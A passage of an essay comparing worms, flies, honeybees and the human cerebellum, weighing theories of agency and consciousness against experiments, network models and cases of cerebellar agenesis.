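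The worm and the fly both have boundaries and maintain themselves, as bacteria do. The evidence for endogenous activity is strong in both. Interneurons kept switching between states for hours in worms held still with no applied stimulus, and the flies kept turning in the white drum.

Integration is less certain. In the worm, signals from neurons close to the muscles change how AIB responds to a smell. *Corollary discharge promotes a sustained motor state in a neural circuit* describes a similar loop for temperature, in which a copy of the movement command returns to a neuron that processes sensory signals and keeps the worm moving forward through brief dips in temperature. Yet disabling RIM, a single pair of cells, had a specific and repeatable effect, which someone could cite to explain behaviour by its parts. Potter and Mitchell would answer that what RIM does depends on the rest of the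 network, and the experiments support this too.

*The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* presents evidence against strong integration in the fly's brain. In the paper's model, small groups of neurons act largely independently, and stimulating one group has little effect on the others, even though short paths link almost any two neurons. The model is based on anatomy, which can miss a lot, as the worm shows, so stimulation experiments are needed to test it.

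Neither animal offers much of a test of low-level indeterminacy as a condition for agency. If quantum physics leaves the next state of every physical system open, as Potter and Mitchell argue, then rocks meet this condition too. Physicists also disagree about how to interpret quantum theory, and the variability in the fly experiment seems to come mostly from a deterministic process.

Multiple realisability needs some adjusting for these animals. The example of a neuron that fires above a threshold doesn't fit the worm well, because its neurons lack the classical spikes of mammalian neurons. Many neurons in the early stages of a fly's visual system don't spike either. But the worm neurons AIB, RIM and AVA have distinct on and off states, and a range of activity levels counts as on. Whole neurons can also be redundant. *Redundant neural circuits regulate olfactory integration* reports that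 signals from either of two types of sensory neuron can block the worm's response to isoamyl alcohol when a repellent smell is present.

Both animals have a history that shapes what they do, through evolution and learning. Both also seem to meet the condition about norms, since food and heat matter to the whole animal and not to individual neurons. Overall, both animals meet the conditions fairly well. But Potter and Mitchell give no rule for combining the eight conditions into a score, so their framework doesn't show how much more of an agent the fly is than the worm, or whether its additional neurons make it one.

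Potter and Mitchell require more than these eight conditions for free will. The philosopher Helen Steward requires less. In *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), she argues that an animal that settles what its own body does is already an agent in the sense that matters for free will, even if it can't reflect on its choices. To settle something, the animal must decide a matter that was still open until it acted, so Steward thinks this kind of agency is impossible if earlier events fix everything that follows.

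In the smell experiment, the smell alone doesn't determine whether the worm reverses. If the state of its interneurons at that moment does, and earlier events fixed that state, the worm has nothing left to settle and wouldn't qualify as an agent. Gordus and colleagues found that these states vary widely in how long they last, but could not tell whether the variation comes from chance, chaos or just a complicated mechanism.

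## The honeybee: what a million neurons can do

A honeybee has 810,000 neurons, almost six times as many as a fruit fly and about 2,700 times as many as a roundworm. Roughly 340,000 of them are Kenyon cells, tiny neurons packed into the mushroom bodies. Most of the others are in the optic lobes, which process what the eyes see. That leaves relatively few for everything else, including steering and deciding what to do next.

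Small groups of cells do a lot in a bee's brain. Klein and Barron (2016), in *Insects have the capacity for subjective experience*, note that the human nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, is larger than a bee's whole brain. In a bee, a few neurons with widely spreading branches do a similar job. Klein and Barron accept that larger brains are probably more precise, store more and withstand damage better.

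### Counting, matching and dancing

A forager that finds sugar water takes it home and comes back for more every few minutes, so researchers can give the same bee dozens of trials in a day. In 2018, Scarlett Howard and colleagues used this to test whether honeybees can put numbers in order. They offered bees pairs of cards with one to four shapes. Some bees got sugar for choosing the card with fewer shapes and others for choosing the card with more. The researchers then offered the first group a card with no shapes alongside a card with shapes. The bees tended to choose the empty card, and chose it more often when the other card had more shapes. Howard and colleagues concluded that bees grasp "less than" and "greater than", and treat zero as a number at the bottom of the scale.

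In a 2001 paper, Martin Giurfa and colleagues tested whether honeybees can learn what "same" means. Each bee flew past a coloured disc, say a blue one, at the entrance to a Y-shaped maze. Inside, it chose between a blue arm and a yellow arm, with sugar in the arm that matched the disc. On other trials the disc was yellow, so a bee couldn't succeed by always choosing one colour. After training, the researchers replaced the colours with black-and-white stripes, vertical or horizontal. The bees chose the matching stripes more often than chance, although nobody had rewarded them for it. Bees that had learned to match smells could also match colours, and other bees learned to choose the option that didn't match.

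Honeybees also learn from one another. A returning forager tells others where food is with the waggle dance, in which the angle of a straight run gives the direction and its duration gives the distance. In 2023, Shihao Dong and colleagues set up colonies of young bees, all the same age, with no experienced dancers to follow. These bees' first dances were more disordered than those of bees in ordinary colonies, with larger errors in the angle and the wrong distances. The angles improved with practice, but the distances stayed wrong for the rest of the bees' lives. So the dance, which biologists long described as innate, is partly learned.

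In 2017, Olli Loukola and colleagues reported that bumblebees could learn a much less natural task, rolling a small ball to a target for sugar, by watching. Bees that had seen another bee do it succeeded most often, those that had seen a hidden magnet move the ball did less well, and those that had seen no demonstration did worst. The researchers had glued down all the balls except the one furthest from the target, so the demonstrator always moved that one. When the observers had their turn, they usually moved the ball nearest the target, even if it was a different colour. So they did not just copy what they saw, though watching may only have drawn their attention to the ball and the target.

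Researchers call this last kind of suggestion a killjoy explanation, because it replaces an impressive ability with a simpler one. The matching experiment has one too. Neurons often respond less strongly to something they have just responded to. A bee that has passed a blue disc may therefore have a weaker response to the blue arm than to the yellow one, and it could learn to fly towards whichever arm produces less activity. That rule works equally well for stripes and smells. It requires a short memory, but the neurons' weakened response provides that memory, so the bee doesn't need a representation of sameness.

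Vasas and Chittka (2018), in *Insect-Inspired Sequential Inspection Strategy Enables an Artificial Network of Four Neurons*, mention computer modelling that supports a simple circuit for matching. They also give the example of bees, which can learn to choose patterns in which one shape is above or below a reference shape. Recordings of their flight paths suggest that they inspect only the bottom of each pattern. If the reference shape is there, the other shape must be above it, so the bee only has to recognise one shape in one place.

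### Four neurons that estimate number

Vasas and Chittka offer their own killjoy explanation of how bees count. They built an artificial network of four units that can do the number tasks, provided the bee flies over the shapes one at a time.

At a distance of one or two centimetres, a bee sees only a small part of the card, so flying across it is like moving a spotlight over a page. The network's first neuron responds whenever the brightness in that spotlight changes. It sends signals to two memory neurons, each of which also feeds back to itself, so that its activity fades gradually instead of stopping at once. One gets a strong signal and is close to its maximum after any recent change. The other gets a weak signal and builds up a little with each change. The fourth neuron subtracts the second memory from the first:

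E = M₁ − M₂

Here E is the evaluation, M₁ is the memory of a recent change and M₂ is the running count. Suppose for simplicity that neither memory fades during the scan, M₁ stays at 1, and M₂ rises by 0.05 at each change. Every shape causes two changes, one as the spotlight moves onto it and one as it moves off. After two shapes, E is 0.8, and after four it is 0.6. A bee that leaves if E falls below 0.65, and otherwise lands when it reaches the end of the card, will land on cards with two shapes and reject cards with four. To choose the larger number, it only has to reverse the rule.

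With realistic visual input, the network reproduced the landings and rejections of a real bee that had learned to choose two shapes rather than four. It also matched the results of Howard's experiment, including the preference for an empty card and the greater accuracy when the numbers were further apart. Unlike the bees, it succeeded in choosing zero over two. The network never compares two cards, and none of its units stands for a particular number.

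Earlier models needed more units because they processed the whole display at once. *Counting insects* describes an influential model with 530 units, which could reliably tell two items from three but was only slightly better than chance at telling three from four. Four units are enough in the later model mainly because the bee's movements separate the shapes before the network processes them. The number of neurons a task needs therefore depends on how the animal uses its body, and an animal that can take its time may need fewer.

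But a bee uses more than four neurons to count. The network does not control the bee's flight, remember which shapes the bee has already visited or set its own threshold, and it gets its input from many other visual cells. Its units are also simpler than real neurons. Vasas and Chittka think a real circuit might need tens of memory neurons to cope with noise, which is still a tiny fraction of a bee's brain. *Numerical Cognition Based on Precise Counting with a Single Spiking Neuron* points out that Vasas and Chittka tuned the connections by hand, so their model does not explain how a bee could learn them.

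Showing that a simple circuit could do the task also doesn't show that bees use it. Nobody recorded the flight paths in Howard's experiment, so Vasas and Chittka had to assume an idealised one. MaBouDi, Galpayage Dona and colleagues (2020), in *Bumblebees Use Sequential Scanning of Countable Items in Visual Patterns*, report that bumblebees do inspect the items one by one. Other predictions of the network would be stronger evidence for it if confirmed. A delay in the middle of a scan should make bees underestimate the number, because the running count fades. Bees should also be unable to learn to choose the middle of three numbers, since the rule can only pick out high or low values.

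Vasas and Chittka conclude that the network solves these problems without any concept or understanding. That seems right about the network, but it is less clear that the result counts against understanding in bees in particular. Vasas and Chittka also suggest that other animals may use similar shortcuts, and nobody has shown that a mouse or a monkey solves such tasks in a more sophisticated way just because it has more neurons.

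### The case for insect experience

An animal could be good at all these tasks without there being anything it is like to be that animal. Klein and Barron argue that insects do have experiences, based on how their brains are organised rather than on clever behaviour. They mean phenomenal consciousness, which they don't think requires self-reflection.

Klein and Barron start from the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker's claim that the human capacity for experience depends on the midbrain and other structures beneath the cortex. Although damage to the cortex can remove whole categories of experience, such as colour, they think no part of it is reliably necessary for having any experience at all. But damage to the midbrain can abolish consciousness, and people coming round from an anaesthetic regain it as structures below the cortex become active again.

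Merker explains this by what these structures do. An animal that moves has to separate changes in the world from changes caused by its own movement, which the hoverflies with rotated heads could not do. It also has to choose one action at a time from several that might meet its needs. The midbrain and neighbouring structures combine sensory information with information about the animal's movements, needs and past learning. This produces a single model of the animal in its surroundings, from its own point of view and weighted by what matters to it. In Merker's view, this model makes experience possible.

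Klein and Barron then look for the same functions in insects. The central complex, in the middle of the insect brain, tracks which way the animal is facing and corrects for its movements. The mushroom bodies store what it has learned about smells and sights, and small groups of neurons adjust its responses depending on whether it is hungry, aroused or asleep. All this information is combined in a region that leads to the motor system. The anatomy is very different from a vertebrate's, but the organisation is similar, so Klein and Barron conclude that insects have the capacity for experience too.

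The psychiatrist Todd Feinberg and the biologist Jon Mallatt, who attribute experience to most vertebrates, had hesitated to attribute it to insects because insect brains are so small. Klein and Barron reply that the number of neurons matters only insofar as it affects organisation, and that insects have "enough neurons to do the job". Their account is based on structure but still requires a minimum size, which they don't specify.

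Not every nervous system qualifies. Box jellyfish have eyes with lenses and hunt actively, but each sense organ steers the nearby muscles without a central model. Roundworms come closer, because they have a centralised nervous system that combines smell, touch, temperature and hunger. But Klein and Barron say worms can't locate objects relative to themselves. A hungry worm moves around more, in no particular direction, whereas a hungry bee flies to a place where it has found food before.

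Worms may be better at spatial modelling than Klein and Barron assumed. They can learn which arm of a T-shaped maze contains food, apparently by touch and by sensing the position of their own bodies, and they still turn that way when the food cues are gone. So a worm's behaviour isn't always a reaction to what is around it at the time. Learning to turn one way is arguably not the same as having a model of the maze, but then the boundary depends on how much spatial modelling is enough, and we can't determine that from behaviour alone.

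In *Phenomenal interface theory*, Klein and Barron (2025) emphasize maps less and now argue that the important step is converting different kinds of information into a common form in which the animal can work out what each possible action is worth. A forager has to weigh nectar, pollen, its own energy and the risk of being eaten, and these may not reduce to a single score. Suppose it can bring home 10 units of nectar, 10 units of pollen or 4 of each. If the bee gave each food a fixed weight and added up the results, it would never choose the mixed load, because 10 units of the more heavily weighted food would always be worth more. But a colony short of both might be better off with the mixed load.

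This gives them another reason to exclude roundworms, whose drives seem to run in parallel and inhibit one another without being converted into a common form. They also think that robot vacuum cleaners probably don't qualify, even though these move around, map rooms and track their own position. How a system solves the problem matters, not just whether it does. Yet Klein and Barron say that the function in question is still unknown, and that it has to be described at the right level of abstraction. The description must be general enough to cover a bee and a human, whose circuits are very different, but specific enough to leave out the robot. Until someone writes such a description, it is hard to check whether a single one can do both.

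### Does the midbrain argument work?

*The search for invertebrate consciousness* describes the original case as an argument from analogy backed by a specific theory. If Merker is wrong about people, the similarities between insects and vertebrates are much weaker evidence that insects are conscious.

Key, Zalucki and Brown (2021), in *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience*, think Merker is wrong. Removing the superior colliculus, the part of the midbrain that Klein and Barron compare with the central complex, has only modest effects on visual awareness in rodents and primates, while damage to the visual cortex makes people blind. Merker also relied on children born without most of their cortex, some of whom respond to people and events around them. Key and colleagues reply that these children often have some cortex left and that some of their responses may be reflexes.

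Their own proposal is also based on structure. They argue that a brain must be aware of its own processing to feel anything, and that this requires layers of circuits that predict what other circuits are about to do. They looked for the necessary connections in the fruit fly's system for detecting harmful stimuli, found none, and concluded that flies don't feel pain. They add that their model may be inadequate and that the fly's anatomy may not be fully known. So two groups who agree that organisation is what matters have reached opposite conclusions about insects.

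Klein and Barron had anticipated some of this. Their claim is about the capacity to have any experience, so they can accept that losing the visual cortex removes visual experience. In *Insect consciousness* (2016), a reply to critics, they add that an animal that has lost its cortex is different from one that never had one, because in mammals the cortex may have taken over work that older structures used to do. This is plausible, but it makes their evidence harder to interpret. If a function can move from one part of the brain to another, where it happens in people is weaker evidence of where it happens in bees.

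Other critics asked why bees couldn't be "natural zombies", the philosopher Sean Allen-Hermanson's phrase for animals that carry out all these functions without feeling anything. Klein and Barron reply that preferring the explanation without experience assumes that experience is advanced and unusual, which they dispute. Their reply answers the charge that they have an extra burden of proof, but it isn't evidence that bees feel anything. In *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025) find support for insect consciousness in studies of emotion, attention, prediction, sleep and brain anatomy, but say that there can still be no formal certainty.

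The argument answers the objection that a bee has too few neurons for experience, but it does much less to establish its conclusion. If experience depends on some kind of integrated control, there is no obvious reason why 810,000 neurons would be too few, since a bee clearly has such control. Whether experience does depend on integrated control is a question about consciousness in general, and evidence about bees alone can't settle it.

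### Unlimited associative learning

Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka use a different criterion, which doesn't require a theory of the midbrain. They look for a kind of learning that only conscious animals seem to have.

In associative learning, an animal connects one thing with another, such as a sound with food or pressing a lever with a reward. *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning* defines unlimited associative learning as the kind that allows a practically limitless number of associations and learned actions. An animal with this ability can learn about new combinations of features, not just single features. It can also link events separated in time, use what it has already learned as a basis for learning something else, and revise what it has learned when circumstances change.

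Honeybees can learn that smell A means sugar and smell B means sugar, but that the two together mean no sugar. An animal that only added up the values of the smells would expect the mixture to be the best of the three. To learn that the mixture means no sugar, it has to treat the mixture as something different from the sum of its parts.

A bee's brain also couldn't have one neuron for every combination of features. Twenty features, each present or absent, can combine in 1,048,576 ways, which is more than the number of neurons in the brain. The brain has to represent combinations by patterns of activity, with each neuron taking part in many patterns. Its size still limits how many associations a bee can remember at once, so "unlimited" refers only to the range of things a bee could learn.

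Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, call this kind of learning a transition marker, by which they mean that if an animal has it, its ancestors had already made the transition from non-conscious to conscious life. The learning is evidence of that transition rather than what consciousness consists of.

The choice of marker depends on what people can learn unconsciously. *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*, a review of Ginsburg and Jablonka's book, reports that people can learn a surprising amount this way. For instance, they can learn to fear images shown too briefly to notice. Ginsburg and Jablonka can accept this as long as the learning is of a limited kind. The marker would be much less convincing if experiments showed that people could learn about new combinations, or across gaps in time, without being aware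 of the stimuli.

The two accounts agree about bees but give different reasons. Klein and Barron ask whether the brain is organised in the right way, whereas Ginsburg and Jablonka ask what the animal can learn. Klein and Barron say they don't see the two approaches as conflicting, but the approaches could still give different answers about a particular animal, such as one that learned flexibly about smells but had no sense of where things were.

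### Five computational architectures

In *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, Barron, Halina and Klein (2023) extend this focus on organisation to cognition in general. They compare nervous systems by their computational architecture, meaning the operations a system can perform, what it can represent and remember, and how it can order its steps. They propose that a few changes in architecture largely determined what kinds of minds could evolve.

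| Architecture | Examples | How signals flow | What it allows | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | Jellyfish, hydra | Locally, from sensors to nearby muscles | Coordinating a large body, simple learning | Poor at combining information |
| Centralised | Flatworms, roundworms | Mostly forwards, through a brain | Combining the senses, controlling specialised limbs | Vulnerable to damage at the centre |
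| Recurrent | Bees, flies | In loops, from later stages back to earlier ones | Working memory, learning about events separated in time | Needs more training |
| Laminated | Birds, mammals, octopuses | Through several interacting loops in parallel | Using the same information in different ways at once | Processes can interfere with one another |
| Reflective | Humans | As in laminated brains, but the brain can represent and change the flow | Reorganising how it does a task, using symbolic language | A long childhood |

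Lamination, despite the name, doesn't require layers. Birds have clusters of neurons where mammals have layers of cortex, but Barron and colleagues think the two probably work in much the same way. Reflection is a computer science term for a program's ability to read and change its own instructions.

Unlike Ginsburg and Jablonka, Barron and colleagues avoid defining the transitions by abilities. If an ability was useful as soon as it appeared, ordinary natural selection explains it, and no special kind of transition is needed. If it only became useful to much later descendants, it is unclear why it evolved. A change in architecture can avoid this problem by first doing an old job more efficiently. The three-unit loop described earlier, run for 100 time steps, did the same work as a feed-forward chain of 300 units. An animal that evolved such a loop might save energy without gaining a new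 ability, and its descendants could later use the loop for memory.

The five types are not a ranking. A roundworm can survive damage that would cripple a more complicated animal. In an article for The Conversation, the researchers point out that a bee is fully functional as soon as its wings dry and can learn to navigate for kilometres around the hive in less than 20 minutes of flying, whereas a human can't walk until about age one.

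The borders between the types are not sharp, however. Barron and colleagues call the roundworm's control feed-forward, though they acknowledge that it has recurrent connections. Among the connections that all adult worms share, only about 45% run forwards, while 35% link neurons at the same stage and 20% run back. The experiments on RIM also showed that feedback has a large effect on what the worm does. The overall flow can still be said to run from sensing to movement, but only by judging which connections matter most. Going by a simple count, the worm would be closer to the bee.

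### Testing the architectures on artificial grammars

Animals with different architectures also differ in size, bodies and ways of life, so comparing them can't show what the architecture contributes. Voudouris, Barron and colleagues used artificial networks instead in *Exploring Major Transitions in the Evolution of Biological Cognition* (2025). All three researchers behind the 2023 proposal took part, so this was not an independent test, but some of the results went against what they might have hoped for.

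Each network had to learn to tell whether a string of 12 letters followed a rule. The seven types of rule require increasingly powerful machines to recognise in general. The simplest type specifies which letters can stand next to each other. A harder type requires a sequence to repeat the right number of times. If the number has to be even, "abababababab" is allowed because it repeats "ab" six times, but "abcdabcdabcd" is not, because it repeats "abcd" three times. In the hardest, context-sensitive type, the first letter limits what the fifth can be, the fifth limits the ninth, and so on through the string.

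Voudouris and colleagues generated 500 correct and 500 incorrect strings for each grammar. They trained networks with 32 to 512 neurons and one to three layers, then tested them on strings not used in training. Feed-forward networks received the whole string at once. Recurrent networks processed it one to 12 letters at a time and carried information from each step to the next. Some recurrent networks also had gates, components that control how much of the previous state the network keeps, which makes training more stable.

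The percentages below come from a statistical model that adjusts for the number of neurons and layers, among other things.

| What the rule restricts | Feed-forward | Plain recurrent | Gated recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which short sequences can appear | 96.49 | 95.52 | 97.81 |
| Which must appear | 91.20 | 88.12 | 93.20 |
| How often they appear | 92.53 | 89.16 | 93.74 |
| Their order | 92.72 | 90.33 | 93.38 |
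| The number of repeats | 86.83 | 87.11 | 89.63 |
| How two halves match (context-free) | 92.53 | 91.59 | 95.46 |
| How three parts match (context-sensitive) | 92.77 | 93.23 | 96.50 |

Gated networks did best on every type of grammar, and their advantage over feed-forward networks was largest on the three hardest. On context-sensitive grammars, their error rate was 3.5%, against 7.2% for feed-forward networks. Plain recurrent networks mostly did worse than feed-forward ones, so at least with this training, only gated loops consistently improved performance.

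The paper is inconsistent about the plain networks. According to its text, they did significantly worse than feed-forward networks on every type except the one involving repeats, where there was no significant difference. But the percentages in its table are slightly higher for the plain networks on both context-sensitive grammars and repeats, though the differences printed beside them are negative. The discussion then describes both kinds of recurrent network as having an advantage. The results for gated networks don't have this problem.

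A bigger difficulty is that networks with the same number of neurons can have very different numbers of weights. Take a single hidden layer of 512 neurons. In a feed-forward network that receives 12 letters, each coded by six inputs, every neuron has 72 incoming weights and a constant, which makes 37,376 parameters. In a plain recurrent network that reads one letter at a time, every neuron has six weights for the letter, 512 for the previous state and a constant, which makes 265,728. A standard gated network needs three sets of these, or 797,184. (The paper's methods section says that the researchers varied the number of connections rather than neurons, but that can't be right, because 32 connections would not even be enough to link 72 inputs to one neuron.)

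So the most successful networks may have had about 21 times as many parameters as the feed-forward networks they beat, which could explain the result. But the plain recurrent networks would have had about seven times as many parameters as the feed-forward ones and usually did worse. The comparison therefore suggests that more parameters don't always help, though it doesn't show how much of the gated networks' success came from their structure. A fairer test would give each type of network the same number of parameters as well.

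Fixed-length strings also made the task easier. A network that receives five letters at a time can solve the context-sensitive grammars by checking the first and last letters in each window, without storing earlier letters. On longer strings of varying length, memory might matter more and the differences might be larger. Voudouris and colleagues stress that they tested what networks can learn in a limited time, not what they could do in principle.

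Voudouris and colleagues tested lamination by dividing the hidden layers into two separate channels that joined at the end. This improved feed-forward networks by 0.08 percentage points and made plain recurrent networks 0.86 points worse. On context-sensitive grammars, accuracy fell from 94.70% to 94.16%. Dividing a recurrent layer in two removes half of the connections within it, so having fewer parameters might explain the small loss. The channels also couldn't influence each other until the last layer, whereas the parallel systems in a bird's or a mammal's brain interact all the time. The researchers suggest that lamination may need some way of coordinating the channels, and that its benefits might show up in tasks more like learning a song or making a tool.

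## The human cerebellum: four fifths of the brain's neurons

Comparing two parts of the same human brain avoids some problems of comparing animals with different bodies and ways of life. The cerebellum has about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, while the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has about 16 billion. Yet people can lose most of the cerebellum, or grow up without one, and still talk, work and raise children.

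### One circuit, repeated

Magielse, Heuer and colleagues report in *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* (2022) that the cerebellum takes up only about 10% of the brain's volume. It can hold so many neurons because most are granule cells, which are tiny and have on average just four short dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives signals.

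Mossy fibres carry signals into the cerebellum from the senses, the spinal cord and, through a relay in the brainstem, the cerebral cortex. Each granule cell receives input from about four mossy fibres. Its output fibre rises towards the surface, splits in two and runs sideways as a parallel fibre, passing through the flat, fan-shaped branches of many Purkinje cells. Each Purkinje cell combines signals from a huge number of parallel fibres. Its output inhibits neurons deep in the cerebellum, which send signals to the rest of the brain.

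Every Purkinje cell also receives a climbing fibre, which is thought to signal errors. Suppose a puff of air repeatedly hits someone's eye shortly after a tone. The mossy fibres carry signals from the tone, and the climbing fibre carries signals from the puff. When the two coincide, the synapses between the active parallel fibres and the Purkinje cell become weaker. Eventually the Purkinje cell falls quiet after the tone and stops inhibiting the deeper neurons, so the person blinks just before the puff arrives.

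This circuit repeats across almost the whole surface of the cerebellum. According to *Small but Mighty*, chemical markers distinguish its regions better than neuron types do. Neighbouring patches mostly process their own inputs and have little effect on one another. *Consciousness as a State of Matter* (2014) compares the flow of information through the cerebellum to water running down a river, because each neuron mainly affects those downstream.

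The main route through the cerebellum is feed-forward, but not every connection is. Parallel fibres excite some cells that send inhibitory signals back to the granule cells. The cerebellum also forms closed loops with the cerebral cortex. Magielse and colleagues describe how areas of the cortex, including ones involved in planning and language, send signals to the cerebellum and receive signals back through the thalamus, a relay in the middle of the brain.

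### Counting synapses instead

The cerebellum has most of the brain's neurons but probably not most of its synapses. Common estimates give it 15 to 30 million Purkinje cells, each with around 150,000 synapses from parallel fibres, or 2.3 to 4.5 trillion in all. Four inputs to each of 69 billion granule cells add only about 0.3 trillion. The whole brain has at least 100 trillion synapses, so the cerebellum would have at most 5% of them. This rough calculation leaves out some smaller groups of connections, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of ten for the cerebellum to have half of the brain's synapses.

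Someone who thinks that numbers explain minds could therefore count synapses, which are also more like the parameters of an artificial network than neurons are. This would put the cerebral cortex well ahead of the cerebellum, but choosing synapses for that reason would be circular. A better reason is that neurons affect one another through synapses, which makes their interaction matter as well as their number. That is partly a structure-based account, although a synapse count still doesn't show which neurons affect which.

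### People without a cerebellum

*A new case of complete primary cerebellar agenesis* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2014) describes a 24-year-old woman who went to hospital with dizziness, nausea and vomiting. Scans showed no trace of a cerebellum. She had first stood unaided at four and walked unaided at seven, and nobody could understand her speech until she was six. She had never run, jumped or gone to school. But she was married and had a daughter, and her doctors described her mental impairment as mild and her problems with movement as moderate.

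In *Absence of associative motor learning and impaired time perception*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2018) compared a 26-year-old woman, apparently the same patient, with 12 people of a similar age. She couldn't learn to blink in anticipation of a stimulus, even after a week of intensive training. When she reproduced time intervals, she made those of less than a second too long and longer ones too short. Other parts of her brain had not taken over these functions, even though she had lived without a cerebellum since birth.

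*Two Curious Cases of Complete Cerebellar Agenesis* (Leck and Pickett, 2021) describes a 55-year-old accountant with back pain and a 70-year-old retired mechanic with headaches. Both had slurred speech and lifelong trouble with balance, but normal strength and sensation. Doctors had diagnosed the accountant with cerebral palsy when she was two, and nobody had ever scanned her head. The mechanic had left school after fifth grade.

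Other patients are much more impaired. *Clinical and MRI findings of cerebellar agenesis in two living adult patients* (2016) reports severe cognitive impairment in a 61-year-old man and mild impairment in a 26-year-old woman. The 48-year-old man in *Learning to live without the cerebellum* (2015) had severe delays in movement, thinking and emotional development as a child, but improved over the years. *Small but Mighty* calls it a "neuromyth" that people born without a cerebellum can be entirely unimpaired, because all the well-studied cases had problems with both movement and cognition.

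Case reports like these generally give more detail about how someone walks, speaks and performs on tests than about what the person experiences. The evidence that these people are conscious is the same as for anyone else. They complain of pain and dizziness, answer questions and describe their lives.

The evidence also comes from few people. Wu and colleagues counted 11 living cases reported by 2018. *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria Associated with Rare Variants* reports that small pieces of cerebellum usually remain, that the data on behaviour are sparse and inconsistent, and that many people with the condition die early. The adults doctors can examine may therefore be less impaired than most people with the condition.

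The facts of even a single case can be hard to establish. Anatomists who dissected the body of H.C., a man who died in 1939 aged 76, found that he had no cerebellum. In 1994 the neuroscientist Mitchell Glickstein dismissed stories about how well H.C. had moved as a medical myth. Boyd challenges Glickstein's view in *Cerebellar agenesis revisited*, using new medical information and details of H.C.'s employment.

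A brain that grows without a cerebellum may also develop differently, so these patients can't show exactly what a cerebellum does in an ordinary brain. Tononi and Koch report that adults who lose their cerebellum through a stroke or an injury walk unsteadily and slur their speech, but don't complain of being less conscious.

### Tononi and Koch's argument

Tononi and Koch use these patients to argue that a large number of neurons does not guarantee consciousness. The cerebellum has far more neurons than the cerebral cortex and seems just as complicated, but people who lose nearly all of their cerebellum remain conscious. Tononi and Koch therefore look for an explanation in how the two structures are organised.

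Under IIT, the cortex should have a high Φ because its parts do different things but also interact quickly and effectively. The cerebellum consists of small, sheet-like modules that process their inputs largely independently, so separating them would destroy little of the cerebellum's causal power over itself. IIT therefore implies that the cerebellum is a collection of many tiny complexes rather than one large one, although this is inferred from anatomy and not calculated.

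In *Shannon information and integrated information*, Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2024) accept that researchers can infer some of what a person is thinking or feeling from activity in the cerebellum, but deny that this makes the activity conscious. An observer can likewise tell the time from a tree's shadow without the tree being aware of the time.

The patients show that a person can be conscious without a cerebellum, but they don't show that a cerebellum has no experiences. If it had experiences separate from the person's, the person wouldn't notice losing them and couldn't report the loss. Tononi and Koch can't dismiss this possibility as incoherent, because they believe that cutting the connections between the two halves of the brain produces two separate minds in one head. They need IIT or some other theory to rule out a separate mind in the cerebellum.

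The cases are better evidence against the claim that a person's consciousness is proportional to the number of neurons in their brain. If the rest of the accountant's brain has the usual number, she has about 17 billion neurons, a fifth of the normal total, but nothing in her case suggests that she has only a fifth of the normal amount of experience. Tononi and Koch still expect more neurons and connections to make experience richer when everything else is equal.

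### Other explanations of the same cases

Like IIT, recurrent processing theory can explain why people remain conscious without a cerebellum, because these patients still have the feedback within the sensory cortex that the theory requires. *Specific mechanisms linking network information processing to the generation of qualia* similarly argues that a network produces experience by interpreting its own output, which requires excitatory feedback that the cerebellum's circuits lack.

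In global neuronal workspace theory, the important network is the long-range connections that Perera Molligoda Arachchige and colleagues describe as linking the prefrontal, parietal and cingulate areas of the cortex. In this theory, the cerebellum could be one of many specialised processors that work unconsciously and sometimes contribute to what the workspace broadcasts. Losing it would make some information less accurate or slower to arrive, but the broadcasting would continue. The bee researchers' argument from the midbrain also fits the cases, because these patients still have a midbrain, although the retired mechanic's was unusually small.

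The cerebellum lacks all the features these theories emphasise, so its absence can't show which feature matters. A circuit whose parts were tightly linked by inhibitory connections alone would be a better test. It could have a high Φ under IIT, because switching a neuron off is as much a causal effect as switching it on, but the theory that requires excitatory feedback would predict no experience. Researchers would also need some way to tell whether such a circuit had experiences.

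All these theories also have to explain why the loops between the cerebellum and the cortex don't make the cerebellum part of the conscious system. Tononi and Koch cite simulations in which a loop can leave the main complex and return to it without becoming part of it. A supporter of recurrent processing can say that only feedback within the cortex counts, and a supporter of the workspace theory can say that receiving a broadcast isn't the same as helping to produce it. Each answer is consistent with its theory, but the patients' cases don't provide independent evidence for any of them. The cases are clearer evidence against the importance of the number of neurons than for the importance of any particular structure.

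### How the cerebellum affects thought and feeling

Zaeemzadeh and Tononi say that removing the whole cerebellum wouldn't appreciably change what a person experiences. This seems too strong. Leck and Pickett describe cerebellar cognitive affective syndrome, which can follow cerebellar damage and includes blunted emotion as well as problems with planning, spatial tasks and language. Someone whose emotions have become duller is still conscious, but their experience has probably changed.

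*The cognitive cerebellum*, a recent review, reports that the cerebellum is active in mental tasks that involve no movement, and that thinking is often impaired in inherited diseases that damage it. Coppola (2023), in *A review of the sufficient conditions for consciousness*, cites experiments that stimulated the cerebellum. Across 44 studies, stimulation had a medium-sized effect on how accurately people perceived things. Stimulation experiments are better evidence of a causal role than brain scans, although the stimulation could have worked by changing activity in the cortex.

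Coppola, Allanson and colleagues (2022), in *The complexity of the stream of consciousness*, scanned 18 healthy volunteers, awake and sedated, and 23 patients who were minimally conscious or showed no signs of awareness. They tracked how the pattern of connected activity changed from moment to moment in each of the cortex, the structures beneath it and the cerebellum. These changes were clearly related to how conscious people were in the cortex and the structures beneath it, but the relationship was only borderline in the cerebellum.

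A second analysis compared activity with the brain's physical wiring. In more conscious people, the relationship between the two varied in more complex ways, including in the cerebellum. But the cerebellum's effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the other two parts. Coppola and colleagues suggest that a normally developed cerebellum helps shape the stream of consciousness, even though it may be neither necessary nor sufficient for consciousness.

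With that distinction, Tononi and Koch can answer much of the evidence against them. The eye also shapes experience, since damage to it changes what a person sees, but few people think an eye sees by itself. The cerebellum could likewise affect what people think and feel without having thoughts or feelings of its own.

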